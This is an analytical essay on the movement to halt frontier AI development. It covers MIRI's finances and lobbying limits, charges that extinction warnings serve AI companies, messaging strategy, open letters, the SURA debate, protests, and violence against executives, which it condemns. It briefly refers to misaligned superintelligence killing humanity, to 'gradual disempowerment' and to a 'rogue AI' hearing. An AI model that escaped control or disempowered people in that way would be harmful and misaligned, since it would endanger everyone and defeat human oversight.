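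One person can take several of these roles. Aaron Scher co-wrote the research agenda and the draft agreement, argued for regulation on television, and in 2026 wrote a policy statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

There is a good case for combining research with campaigning. A doctor who finds that a drug is killing patients should publish the result and also warn the public, and the warning doesn't make people think less of the research. Research can also improve the campaign. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to keep talking to very technical audiences as a way of "putting ourselves on trial", because only they could hold it to a high standard.

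The objection is that a campaigner has already decided on the answer. If Scher's team found that nobody could verify a halt, it would have to publish a result that undermined its employer's main demand. Critics also doubt that MIRI's research justifies how confident it sounds in public. A commenter on MIRI's strategy complained, as Mechanize's founders have, that helpful language models had surprised MIRI. The commenter thought the core concerns remained, but asked MIRI's defenders not to pretend that it had a good track record.

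How much the overlap matters depends on whether outsiders can check the work. It does little harm in the work on chips and training limits, because anyone can redo the sums and the team published several facts that a campaigner might have left out, including how hard small clusters are to find. It is a bigger problem for the risk ratings and the probability of extinction, where readers have to rely on MIRI's judgement. The institute also presents that probability differently to different audiences. In the draft agreement, its researchers argue that governments should act even if the chance of extinction is only 10%, while on donotaccept.ai it tells the public that AI will very likely kill everyone. The two statements are compatible, but readers can accept the researchers' argument with much less trust in MIRI's judgement.

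## Money, tax law and the charge of serving an interest

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, the year it launched the book. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, though it thought fast growth could take spending above $10 million. Of the $8 million, MIRI planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research, which includes most of the governance team's work. (The parts add up to $8.1 million because of rounding.) MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned, so the book doesn't fund any of this work.

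In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, added $1.6 million in matching funds. The $3.4 million total was the best result in MIRI's history but well short of the target. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Moskovitz supplied about 61% of the combined $16.3 million, and the 350 donors about 11%.

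MIRI had gone six years without a fundraiser because of generous gifts in 2020 and 2021. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives these figures from its tax returns:

| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.6M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $25.8M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $1.6M | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.2M | $6.9M | $19.7M |
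| 2024 | $0.6M | $6.5M | $15.2M |

When MIRI turned to public advocacy in 2023, it was spending money it had mostly raised as a research institute, so it is hard to argue that donors bought the change of strategy. It also had nearly three years' spending in reserve, which weakens the cynical objection that falling donations gave it a reason to look for a more exciting message.

The same returns show that in 2024 MIRI paid Yudkowsky about $600,000, up from $188,000 in 2022, and Bourgon and Soares about $240,000 each. Anyone who suspects that people at MIRI profit from alarm can cite Yudkowsky's pay, although senior researchers at the leading AI companies often earn much more.

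### The other groups' money

The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than six times as much as MIRI. Its *Finances* page lists $26.7 million of this as grants to other charities and $5.8 million as media and outreach. A single donor provided 99% of the year's revenue, according to the institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which independent auditors approved. The donor was evidently the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board.

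The foundation's money probably came originally from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time, and the institute says that part of his gift serves as an endowment. It calls him its largest donor by far and says he has no role in its decisions. Tallinn, a smaller donor, is one of its five directors. The institute made $372.7 million in grants in 2022 and ended that year with $11.6 million of its own. Donations rose from $4.9 million in 2023 to $21.1 million in 2024, according to *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, and more than doubled again in 2025.

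Figures for the campaigning groups are patchier. PulseAugur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development* summarises a post in which Andrea Miotti estimates what the group would need to greatly improve its chances of getting a ban. This is the budget he wanted, and ControlAI may have far less. In the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026), ControlAI named gifts as its main source of income and reported no spending on lobbying for February to December 2025. However, the register concerns lobbying in Germany, and ControlAI joined it only in January 2026.

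PauseAI has published plans for several levels of funding. With €600,000 it would hire a campaign director and a press director, so it presumably had less than that when it wrote the plans. Even €600,000 is less than a tenth of MIRI's budget.

### What a charity may do

MIRI and the Future of Life Institute are both nonprofits under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. They pay no federal income tax, and American donors can deduct gifts to them from taxable income. In return, the law forbids them to support or oppose candidates for office and limits how much they can lobby.

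The limit on lobbying applies only to attempts to influence specific legislation. The IRS (the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority) tells charities that this includes bills already before a legislature and particular proposals that an organisation supports or opposes. Urging a senator to vote for a bill is direct lobbying, and urging the public to write to the senator is grassroots lobbying. Warning the public about extinction without mentioning legislation is not lobbying, so MIRI's *Do not accept* film probably doesn't count. MIRI's draft agreement probably doesn't either, because federal regulations treat a treaty as legislation only once the president's representative has begun to negotiate it.

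By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. *Lobbying* (2026), a guide by the law firm Venable, calls this test vague. According to the IRS, a charity that loses its exemption for failing the test owes a tax of 5% of its lobbying spending for the year, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe a further 5%.

Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead, by filing a form known as the 501(h) election. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula. A charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its charitable purposes may spend $225,000 on lobbying, plus 5% of whatever it spends above $1.5 million. At MIRI's median budget for 2026, this comes to:

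$225,000 + 5% × ($8,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $550,000

Up to a quarter of that allowance, $137,500, may go on grassroots lobbying. Under the law, as reproduced by ChangeLab Solutions, a charity that exceeds either limit pays a tax of 25% of the excess, and one that lobbies too much over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption. The total allowance is capped at $1 million, so a charity the size of the Future of Life Institute could spend only about 2% of its budget on lobbying under this rule, while MIRI could spend nearly 7%.

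MIRI has made the election, since its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, includes the part meant only for charities that have done so. MIRI could spend up to $475,435 on lobbying in 2024 and spent $56,933. In 2023 it spent $232,701 out of a possible $427,858. It reported no grassroots lobbying in either year. The totals cover only those two years, which suggests that MIRI made the election in 2023, when it turned to policy. The law doesn't seem to have restricted it much so far, though the grassroots limit could matter if MIRI asked its marchers to demand a particular bill.

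### The election money

Charities can't take part in campaigns, so the election money in the AI debate goes through other organisations. The best known are super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a group of committees opposed to strict regulation, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and hoped to raise $50 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the same effort. These figures are early pledges, targets and gifts, and the committees' final spending in the November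 midterms may have been quite different.

Leading the Future's opening commitments would fund MIRI for about twelve years at its 2026 budget. Part of the money in favour of regulation also came from an AI company, which gives critics some reason to ask whose interests regulation serves.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

In the autumn of 2026, after Coxon's resignation and a Senate hearing on rogue AI, some critics again dismissed the warnings as marketing or as an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning that companies use regulation for their own benefit. The marketing charge has four premises:

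1. A technology that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay more for a technology they believe to be powerful.
3. AI companies therefore gain when people hear about extinction.
4. The organisations that warn of extinction are doing the companies' advertising, whether they mean to or not.

There is some truth in this charge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Yudkowsky didn't want that result, but the charge can be true even if he didn't intend it.

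The third premise is doubtful, however, because it includes only the benefits to the companies. Warnings may impress investors but also frighten voters. Mowshowitz quotes an observer of the Senate hearing who thought every senator there wanted much harsher legal liability for AI developers. That was largely a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face, but if the companies meant talk of danger to be publicity, it was bringing them harmful attention by then.

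Mowshowitz replies that current employees of AI companies rarely speak publicly about extinction because the culture discourages it and because some, especially at Anthropic, lack permission. If the companies wanted to spread the message, he argues, they would not silence the people best placed to deliver it, and worried employees would not feel they had to resign before speaking.

This is good evidence against a coordinated campaign, but it doesn't rule out a subtler kind of marketing. A company might like its chief executive to make impressive, vague remarks about danger while preferring that its engineers not describe particular failures. The silence also isn't complete, since Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while working at Anthropic.

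The charge that extinction warnings serve AI companies is least convincing against MIRI. An AI company might welcome the claim that its product is powerful, but MIRI also asks governments to forbid the next version. Even if the companies did profit from every warning, that would not be evidence that AI is safe.

### The charge that they shut out competitors

The capture charge is more serious, because companies in many industries really have used regulation to protect themselves. It also has four premises:

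1. Warnings of extinction persuade governments to regulate AI.
2. Large companies can afford licences, safety tests and lawyers more easily than small ones, or than developers who give their models away.
3. Regulation therefore protects the large companies from competition.
4. The organisations that call for regulation are serving the large companies, knowingly or not.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the economist Bruce Yandle's account of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. During Prohibition, Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and bootleggers made money from the ban. Andreessen thought the AI debate had both kinds of people, and that anyone who received a salary or grants to spread alarm was probably a bootlegger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear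 to pursue regulatory capture.

The second and third premises are plausible for some rules. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. OpenAI could have afforded a licence much more easily than a new company. A critic can fairly raise the same concern about Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, since the company might help shape rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

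MIRI's proposal is much harder to explain as serving the large AI companies, which would presumably ask for a policy their businesses could survive. Limiting training to 10²⁴ operations would affect the largest companies first, because only they and a few others train above that level. A small company that builds a specialised medical model might hardly notice.

A halt could help the leading AI companies in one way, by preventing newcomers from catching up. The MIRI team's draft lets people go on using existing models but prevents anyone from training a comparable new one, so the companies with the best models on the day of the agreement could go on selling them. But investors value these companies largely for what they expect them to build next, so a permanent lead with today's models would be poor compensation. A weaker rule, such as an expensive licence for frontier training, would protect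 the leaders better and cost them less.

The donors Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If they still hold stakes, a halt to AI development would probably cost them a lot of money, though rules that slowed Anthropic's competitors could make them richer. Their gifts to groups that want a halt are therefore hard to explain as self-interest. The motive for gifts to groups that want milder regulation is less clear.

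OpenAI has pursued a version of the charge in which the competitor is Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company. During its lawsuit with Musk in 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it or its plan to restructure, including the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. It wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was reasonable to ask who funded Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk did not fund it. He also objected that OpenAI had demanded Encode's private messages about a California AI safety bill, which had little to do with Musk.

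The suspicion about the Future of Life Institute had some basis, since Musk paid for its first research grants in 2015. But the institute says it now takes no money from Musk's AI company, Anthropic or any other company trying to build AGI. OpenAI was entitled to look for evidence in its own lawsuit, but it is less clear why it needed a critic's messages about state legislation. Such a demand can cost a small charity a lot in legal fees, even if the charity has nothing to hide.

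### The charge that a few donors manufactured a movement

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the world's most important problems. Critics say that a few rich people close to the movement have created the appearance of widespread alarm:

1. A few donors pay for most of the organisations that warn of extinction.
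2. The same circle also pays for researchers, training programmes and advisers to politicians.
3. What looks like many independent voices is therefore largely one group of people.
4. Without their money, there would be no movement to speak of.

These groups do get much of their money from a few donors. One foundation supplied 99% of the Future of Life Institute's revenue in 2025, and two people gave nearly 80% of what MIRI raised from its fundraiser and the gifts that followed. The donors may not all belong to one circle, however. Moskovitz has long been the largest donor in effective altruism, but Buterin made his fortune in cryptocurrency and says less about what his gifts should achieve.

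The best-known evidence for the second premise is an October 2023 Politico report on AI fellows working in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service paid their salaries and got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund. Critics told Politico that the fellows could focus Congress on distant catastrophes and on rules that suited leading AI companies, with which Open Philanthropy had ties. Horizon denied pushing a policy agenda.

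Outside groups, including scientific societies, have paid for congressional fellows for decades, partly because Congress has few technical experts. Horizon's programme is therefore less unusual than it sounds, but it still involves a conflict of interest. A legislator who takes advice on AI from a fellow should know who pays that fellow, and voters have a reasonable claim to know too.

The Politico story has less to do with MIRI than critics sometimes suggest. In the year it appeared, MIRI received $1.2 million in donations in total and paid for most of its work out of savings, so anyone paying for influence in Washington was giving MIRI little. Moskovitz's $10 million arrived more than two years later.

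On the third premise, the critics have a fair point about how to count supporters. The Future of Life Institute gave $26.7 million to other charities in 2025. If one of its grantees later signs a statement the institute organised, that signature is weaker evidence of independent agreement than one from a trade union funded by its members' fees. The grantee may still sincerely agree, and may have received the grant because it already agreed.

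The fourth premise goes too far. Donors can pay for an advertisement or an office in Washington, but they can't easily pay two-thirds of Americans to tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. Mowshowitz cites the pollster David Shor, who found in autumn 2026 that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In the same period, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. These results are consistent with a worry that is real but fairly shallow. Donors can make shallow concern look like an urgent popular demand, for instance by paying staff to organise thousands of messages to legislators.

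The opponents of regulation also depend on a few rich donors. Andreessen Horowitz pays to promote the public's hopes for AI, though this does not mean that it invented them. To judge how strongly voters feel, a politician could look at what people do at their own expense. PauseAI's volunteers are better evidence than MIRI's advertisements, and the teachers' and actors' unions that endorsed the Future of Life Institute's declaration are better evidence than groups that rely on its grants.

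## How bluntly to state the view, and the place of protest

Groups that expect superintelligence to kill everyone have to decide how much of that view to state in public, and whether to demand a halt or a measure politicians might grant next year. They usually argue about this in terms of the Overton window and the radical flank effect.

Joseph Overton, who worked at a free-market think tank in Michigan, argued in the 1990s that politicians can safely support only policies that the public already finds acceptable. The range of such policies is now called the Overton window. If he was right, campaigners who want a policy outside the window should try to change public opinion first, because voters would punish any politician who backed the policy too early.

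The radical flank effect is the influence, helpful or harmful, that a movement's most extreme groups have on support for its moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines described it in the 1980s after finding that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money from outside donors as militant groups became prominent. The effect is harmful when the public blames the moderates for what the extremists do.

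### MIRI's refusal to bargain

Legislators usually pass laws by trading concessions. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI feared that this process would reduce any serious bill to "ineffective compromises". It concluded that politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. A senator who backed a safety bill only as a favour to a colleague would presumably drop it in exchange for some other concession.

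Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to stay well inside the Overton window, build credibility and avoid seeming weird. The manager rejected this advice for three reasons. Plenty of other organisations were already bargaining, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but softened the message in public. Audiences recognise political manoeuvring and have grown numb to it. Most importantly, MIRI was asking for so much that only the full message could justify it. MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it, and accepted that it might lose some invitations in the short term.

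The first of these reasons supports having one blunt group in a movement full of diplomatic ones. It gives much less support to everyone being blunt, since somebody still has to negotiate the bills. Bluntness also guarantees only that the speaker is sincere, so MIRI could be honestly telling the public something false. One reader of its strategy put the chance of extinction this century below 20%, believed MIRI's staff put it above 80% without a global pause, and thought it premature to shut down a whole field based on informal arguments.

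MIRI has not followed every part of the strategy. In 2024 it was not investing in protests, which it thought didn't suit its strengths. It also wasn't investing in making Yudkowsky more famous, and hoped to find another spokesperson. By 2026 it was collecting pledges for a march of 100,000 people, and Yudkowsky had co-written a bestseller.

### Soares's case for courage

MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which Soares wrote in the summer of 2025, extended the policy to individuals, especially those working on AI policy in Washington. Soares thinks that someone who mentions extinction with embarrassment teaches listeners to find it embarrassing. He described a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out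 humanity was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start in as little as three years.

Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, and one said he had no time. Another, the retired general Jack Shanahan, gave a qualified statement doubting that AI's current course would lead to extinction. Soares also acknowledged that few celebrities answered his emails, that most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so publicly.

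Seven people is a small sample, and a former official can call a book serious without wanting a halt. The silence from Congress matters more, because elected politicians are the ones the Overton window constrains. Some of them have since spoken up. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz credited the book with persuading Representative Greg Casar, who later sponsored a bill with Bernie Sanders. Casar's example supports Soares better than the cover quotes do, though he is only one member of the House.

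Soares also disagreed with a friend about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill the friend had helped draft. Soares described it as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports, but it would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

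The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, while Soares concluded that the bill had not stated its purpose boldly enough. He argued that politicians such as J.D. Vance, who had said that AI regulation would entrench the big technology companies, had never understood the bill as a response to the risk of extinction. In his view, people who believe everyone is about to die and then ask for annual reports look "fishy".

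He conceded that the evidence fitted both explanations. Newsom's stated reason doesn't settle the matter either. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but pointed out that although frankness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

When Soares talks about courage, he means what people say rather than how they say it, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, blames Yudkowsky for a backlash of this kind. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she said that his public behaviour alienated people and made it difficult for her to work publicly on AI safety. Shapira thought she was asking too much of the man who had laid the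 movement's foundation. Elmore herself argues for sending employees of AI companies to jail, so she isn't asking for a milder message.

### Starting from familiar worries

A campaigner could instead begin with job losses, deepfakes or terrorism, and bring up extinction later or not at all. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page Soares and Yudkowsky wrote for the book's online supplement, gives several reasons against this. People notice when a speaker argues half-heartedly. Laws against deepfakes would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. There may also be too little time to spend years leading the public from one subject to the next. Soares and Yudkowsky add that they don't claim to be experts in politics.

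PauseAI has tried appealing to people through concerns other than extinction. One of its staff used to think that people who joined for other reasons would come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often start to care about animals. The group persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, but no one responded. Its media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The staff member now thinks PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does.

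This was only one small organisation adopting other people's causes. The Future of Life Institute has had more success with the teachers' and actors' unions, which already had members and grievances of their own.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the news site Transformer, points out that the familiar worries about AI overlap with the unfamiliar ones. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear mass surveillance both worry about losing power. Some AI safety researchers worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which humans lose influence as AI takes over more of their work and decisions. A campaigner who shares this worry can talk about jobs sincerely, so Soares's complaint about dishonesty doesn't apply.

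### Whether stronger demands cost signatures

If blunt demands drive supporters away, open letters with stronger demands might be expected to collect fewer names. The five best-known public statements don't show this pattern:

| Statement | Demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk |
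| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | More than 100,000 people, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon |
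| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Keep humans in charge of AI | Unions, churches and campaign groups, among others |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Slow frontier development | More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies |

The 2025 statement called for much more than the pause letter and got at least three times as many signatures, but these totals are poor measures of support. The Future of Life Institute let anyone sign the pause letter, and pranksters put Xi Jinping's name on an early version. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) refers to the letter's 30,000 signatories as "experts", which many of them were not. The Center for AI Safety instead sought out notable people for its one-sentence statement. Its short list of well-known names may have taken more effort to gather than a long list of unknown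 ones, and it impressed politicians more.

The letters are also hard to compare because signatories' circumstances changed between them. Hinton did not sign the pause letter in March 2023, when he still worked for Google and didn't want to criticise AI companies publicly. He had left by October 2025, when he signed the call for a prohibition. His example suggests that a person's job can affect whether they sign more than the strength of the demand does.

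A statement's demands seem to affect who signs it. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed a sentence that committed them to nothing in particular, but none of them signed the call for a prohibition. The employees' letter had more than 1,300 signatories, according to *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026). It called for pacing, which would let the signatories keep their jobs. Strong demands therefore probably reduce signatures among people who work for AI companies, but have little effect among the general public. A group that needs the companies' cooperation has reason to ask for less, while one that wants governments to overrule the companies does not need their signatures.

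A letter's wording matters as well as its demand. The pause letter warned of propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control, so people with different fears could sign it. The one-sentence statement mentioned only extinction, so its signatories could not later claim to have been worried about something else.

### The airstrike passage

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In his *TIME* article, published the same month, he predicted that everyone would die if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions. He argued that, to enforce the moratorium he wanted, governments should track all sales of AI chips, be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

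The passage follows logically from the rest of the article. A treaty needs some means of enforcement, and if a single large training run might kill everyone, a limited war could be the lesser evil. But many readers remembered only that Yudkowsky wanted to bomb data centres, and some thought he was encouraging private individuals to do it. He replied that he had meant force used by states under a publicly known rule, and that any country could avoid being attacked by not building the data centre. He also said that violence by individuals would not work.

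Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications staff who had helped edit the article called the wording, but not the policy, a mistake. The staff member wrote that MIRI had not foreseen how people would react, and would probably have reworked the sentence to make its meaning clearer if it had.

MIRI's governance team later kept the policy but softened the wording to "other means at their disposal" in its work on the draft treaty. Opponents will find this much harder to mock, but readers may not realise that it could include an airstrike. MIRI had promised the full, unvarnished message, and the vaguer phrase meets that standard less well than the earlier wording did. MIRI could have avoided both problems by spelling out who may use force, after what warnings and under which agreement.

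The article was also widely read, so it doesn't show that bluntness fails. The prediction that everyone would die was blunt too, but opponents could not turn it into an accusation as easily. The airstrike sentence did more harm because it made the speaker sound dangerous.

### Stopping alone or staying in the race

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a dispute about what to demand of AI companies and their employees. His essay "Against SURA" opposed a strategy he named "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, attributed three demands to its supporters: a company that takes alignment seriously must stop developing AI, even if its rivals carry on; its worried employees must resign, including those who work on alignment; and a country that understands the danger must ban or heavily restrict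 AI progress, even if it expects China to keep racing.

MIRI wants a halt that would bind everyone at once. Alexander also supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he expects it to fail, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which the more careful companies stay ahead of the careless ones. Near the point of real danger, the careful companies would pause among themselves, put all their effort into alignment, and release an aligned system just before the others caught up. If every conscientious company and employee had already quit, nobody would be left to do this.

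Some invented numbers show why people disagree about this trade. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if it does. Unilateral stopping raises the chance of a pause to 15%, but weakens the careful companies and so cuts the chance of surviving a race by a tenth. Then:

chance of survival = chance of a pause × 95% + chance of no pause × chance of surviving a race

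| | Chance of surviving a race | Overall, if careful companies race | Overall, if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about alignment | 75%, or 67.5% if they stop | 77.0% | 71.6% |
| Pessimist about alignment | 10%, or 9% if they stop | 18.5% | 21.9% |

The optimist and the pessimist agree about the effects of stopping, but the optimist should want the careful companies to continue and the pessimist should want them to stop. Alexander is closer to the optimist. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, and in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, he gave a really good version of Plan C more than a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

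Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for both plans, but he doubts that resignations harm Plan C and thinks that in moderation they may help it. If stopping did not reduce the chance of surviving a race, the optimist's figure in the example would rise from 77% to 78%, and the conflict would disappear. Alexander thinks that unilateral stopping would also hurt the chances of a global pause.

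The events of September 2026 support Mowshowitz's last point. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew a great deal of attention, and the pollster David Shor found soon afterwards that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. The attack on Hugging Face had already made people receptive, so the resignation was only part of the cause. Later resignations will probably get less attention. Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, is much less well known than Coxon.

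Another argument for staying close to the companies is that campaigners rely on what company leaders say. Soares advises people to answer sceptics by citing the Nobel laureates, leading researchers and laboratory heads who have acknowledged the danger. Campaigners would find it harder to convince a senator if everyone who shared those worries had left the industry years ago.

Other critics objected to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) called it functionally the same as the cruder view that America should race ahead because Americans are the good guys. Buterin, who has funded much of the Future of Life Institute's work, took his standard from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander had urged people to prefer "asymmetric weapons" such as logical debate, which work better for those who are right, over weapons such as violence, which work equally well for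 anyone. Racing to build powerful AI is a weapon of the second type, because a Chinese company could follow the same plan with the same sincerity, and the two would then race each other.

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that he wanted a bargain first, but that when bargaining fails, nobody should press the better side to surrender. He wrote that he votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil, and that he would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army or one nuclear power to disarm while its enemies kept their weapons.

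Ben Pace answered with different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them.

The right comparison depends on how dangerous the careful company's own product is. A superintelligence that the company failed to align would threaten to kill everyone on Earth, which a Ukrainian victory does not. If the company has a 90% chance of aligning it, the company looks more like Ukraine's army, though it is still taking a one-in-ten risk with the lives of people who never agreed to it. If the chance is only 10%, the company is worse than Pace's militia.

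Geoffrey Irving, one of the former laboratory researchers whom Palisade interviewed, took a middle position. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its frontier training on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. It would lose only part of its lead. Irving added that such a pause may be easier to get than a promise to stop once others do, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions. His plan doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since the company would still have to judge whether its rivals had really stopped, but it would do so after its pause had given them a reason to follow.

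### Protests, blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI keeps its demonstrations lawful. It held its first in May 2023, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, and Elmore led the first American one later that year. In June 2025 its supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse the company of breaking safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul. Extinction also came up in the signs, the speeches and a comic sketch. A broken promise makes a good occasion for a protest because outsiders can check it more easily than a forecast of extinction. PauseAI's British branch announced a "March Against AI Extinction" in London for 21 November 2026.

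Stop AI's members break the law deliberately and accept arrest. They have repeatedly blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them in 2024 and 2025. They planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a minor crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If the defence succeeded, the group hoped to keep blocking the doors legally. Climate protesters have tried the same defence with mixed results. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman to serve him with a subpoena in the case.

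Blocking a door for an afternoon does little to slow OpenAI's research. The group's better argument is that arrests show the public how seriously some people take the danger. It also claimed that OpenAI was defying the public, citing a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, though people who want this can still dislike blockades.

Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, began a hunger strike of about a month outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 2 September 2025. He wanted the company to stop racing toward more powerful AI. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Sheremet after a little over two weeks. They asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if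 the other major companies did the same. Although a hunger strike is an extreme method, this demand was moderate, because DeepMind would have had to stop only if its rivals did too. Hassabis made no such statement during the strike.

A hunger strike harms only the striker, so it is strong evidence that the striker is sincere. It is also hard to reconcile with the charge that warnings of extinction are marketing, though it is not evidence of whether the fear is justified.

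### Threats and violence

In November 2025, Stop AI said that its co-founder Sam Kirchner had assaulted another member in a dispute over access to the group's money. It said he had also renounced nonviolence, and that the other member feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI expelled him, told the police and warned the companies. *WIRED* reported that OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices.

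In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, and reporters found that he had written about extinction from AI and had taken part in PauseAI's open online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no role in the organisation.

News coverage of these groups sometimes also mentions the killings that prosecutors have tied to a small group known as the Zizians. Some of its members came from the rationalist community around LessWrong, but they had fallen out with MIRI's circle by 2019. Their quarrels had little to do with the campaign to halt AI development.

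Critics argue that anyone who tells the public that everyone is about to die should expect some listener to turn violent. The risk is real, because a person who believes the premise may feel that ordinary moral limits no longer apply. This is no more reason for the organisations to hide their view than for climate scientists to hide theirs, but it does give them a duty to explain, often and plainly, why violence is wrong and would fail. An attack on one executive doesn't stop training runs at other companies or in other countries, and it makes governments less willing to listen to people calling for a treaty.

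Sympathy for the attackers also extends well beyond people who worry about superintelligence. According to Transformer, many of those who cheer them online don't spend time on sites like LessWrong. The technology journalist Brian Merchant attributes the attackers' appeal to anger at billionaires who seem accountable to nobody. Toning down the talk of extinction would do little to reduce that anger.

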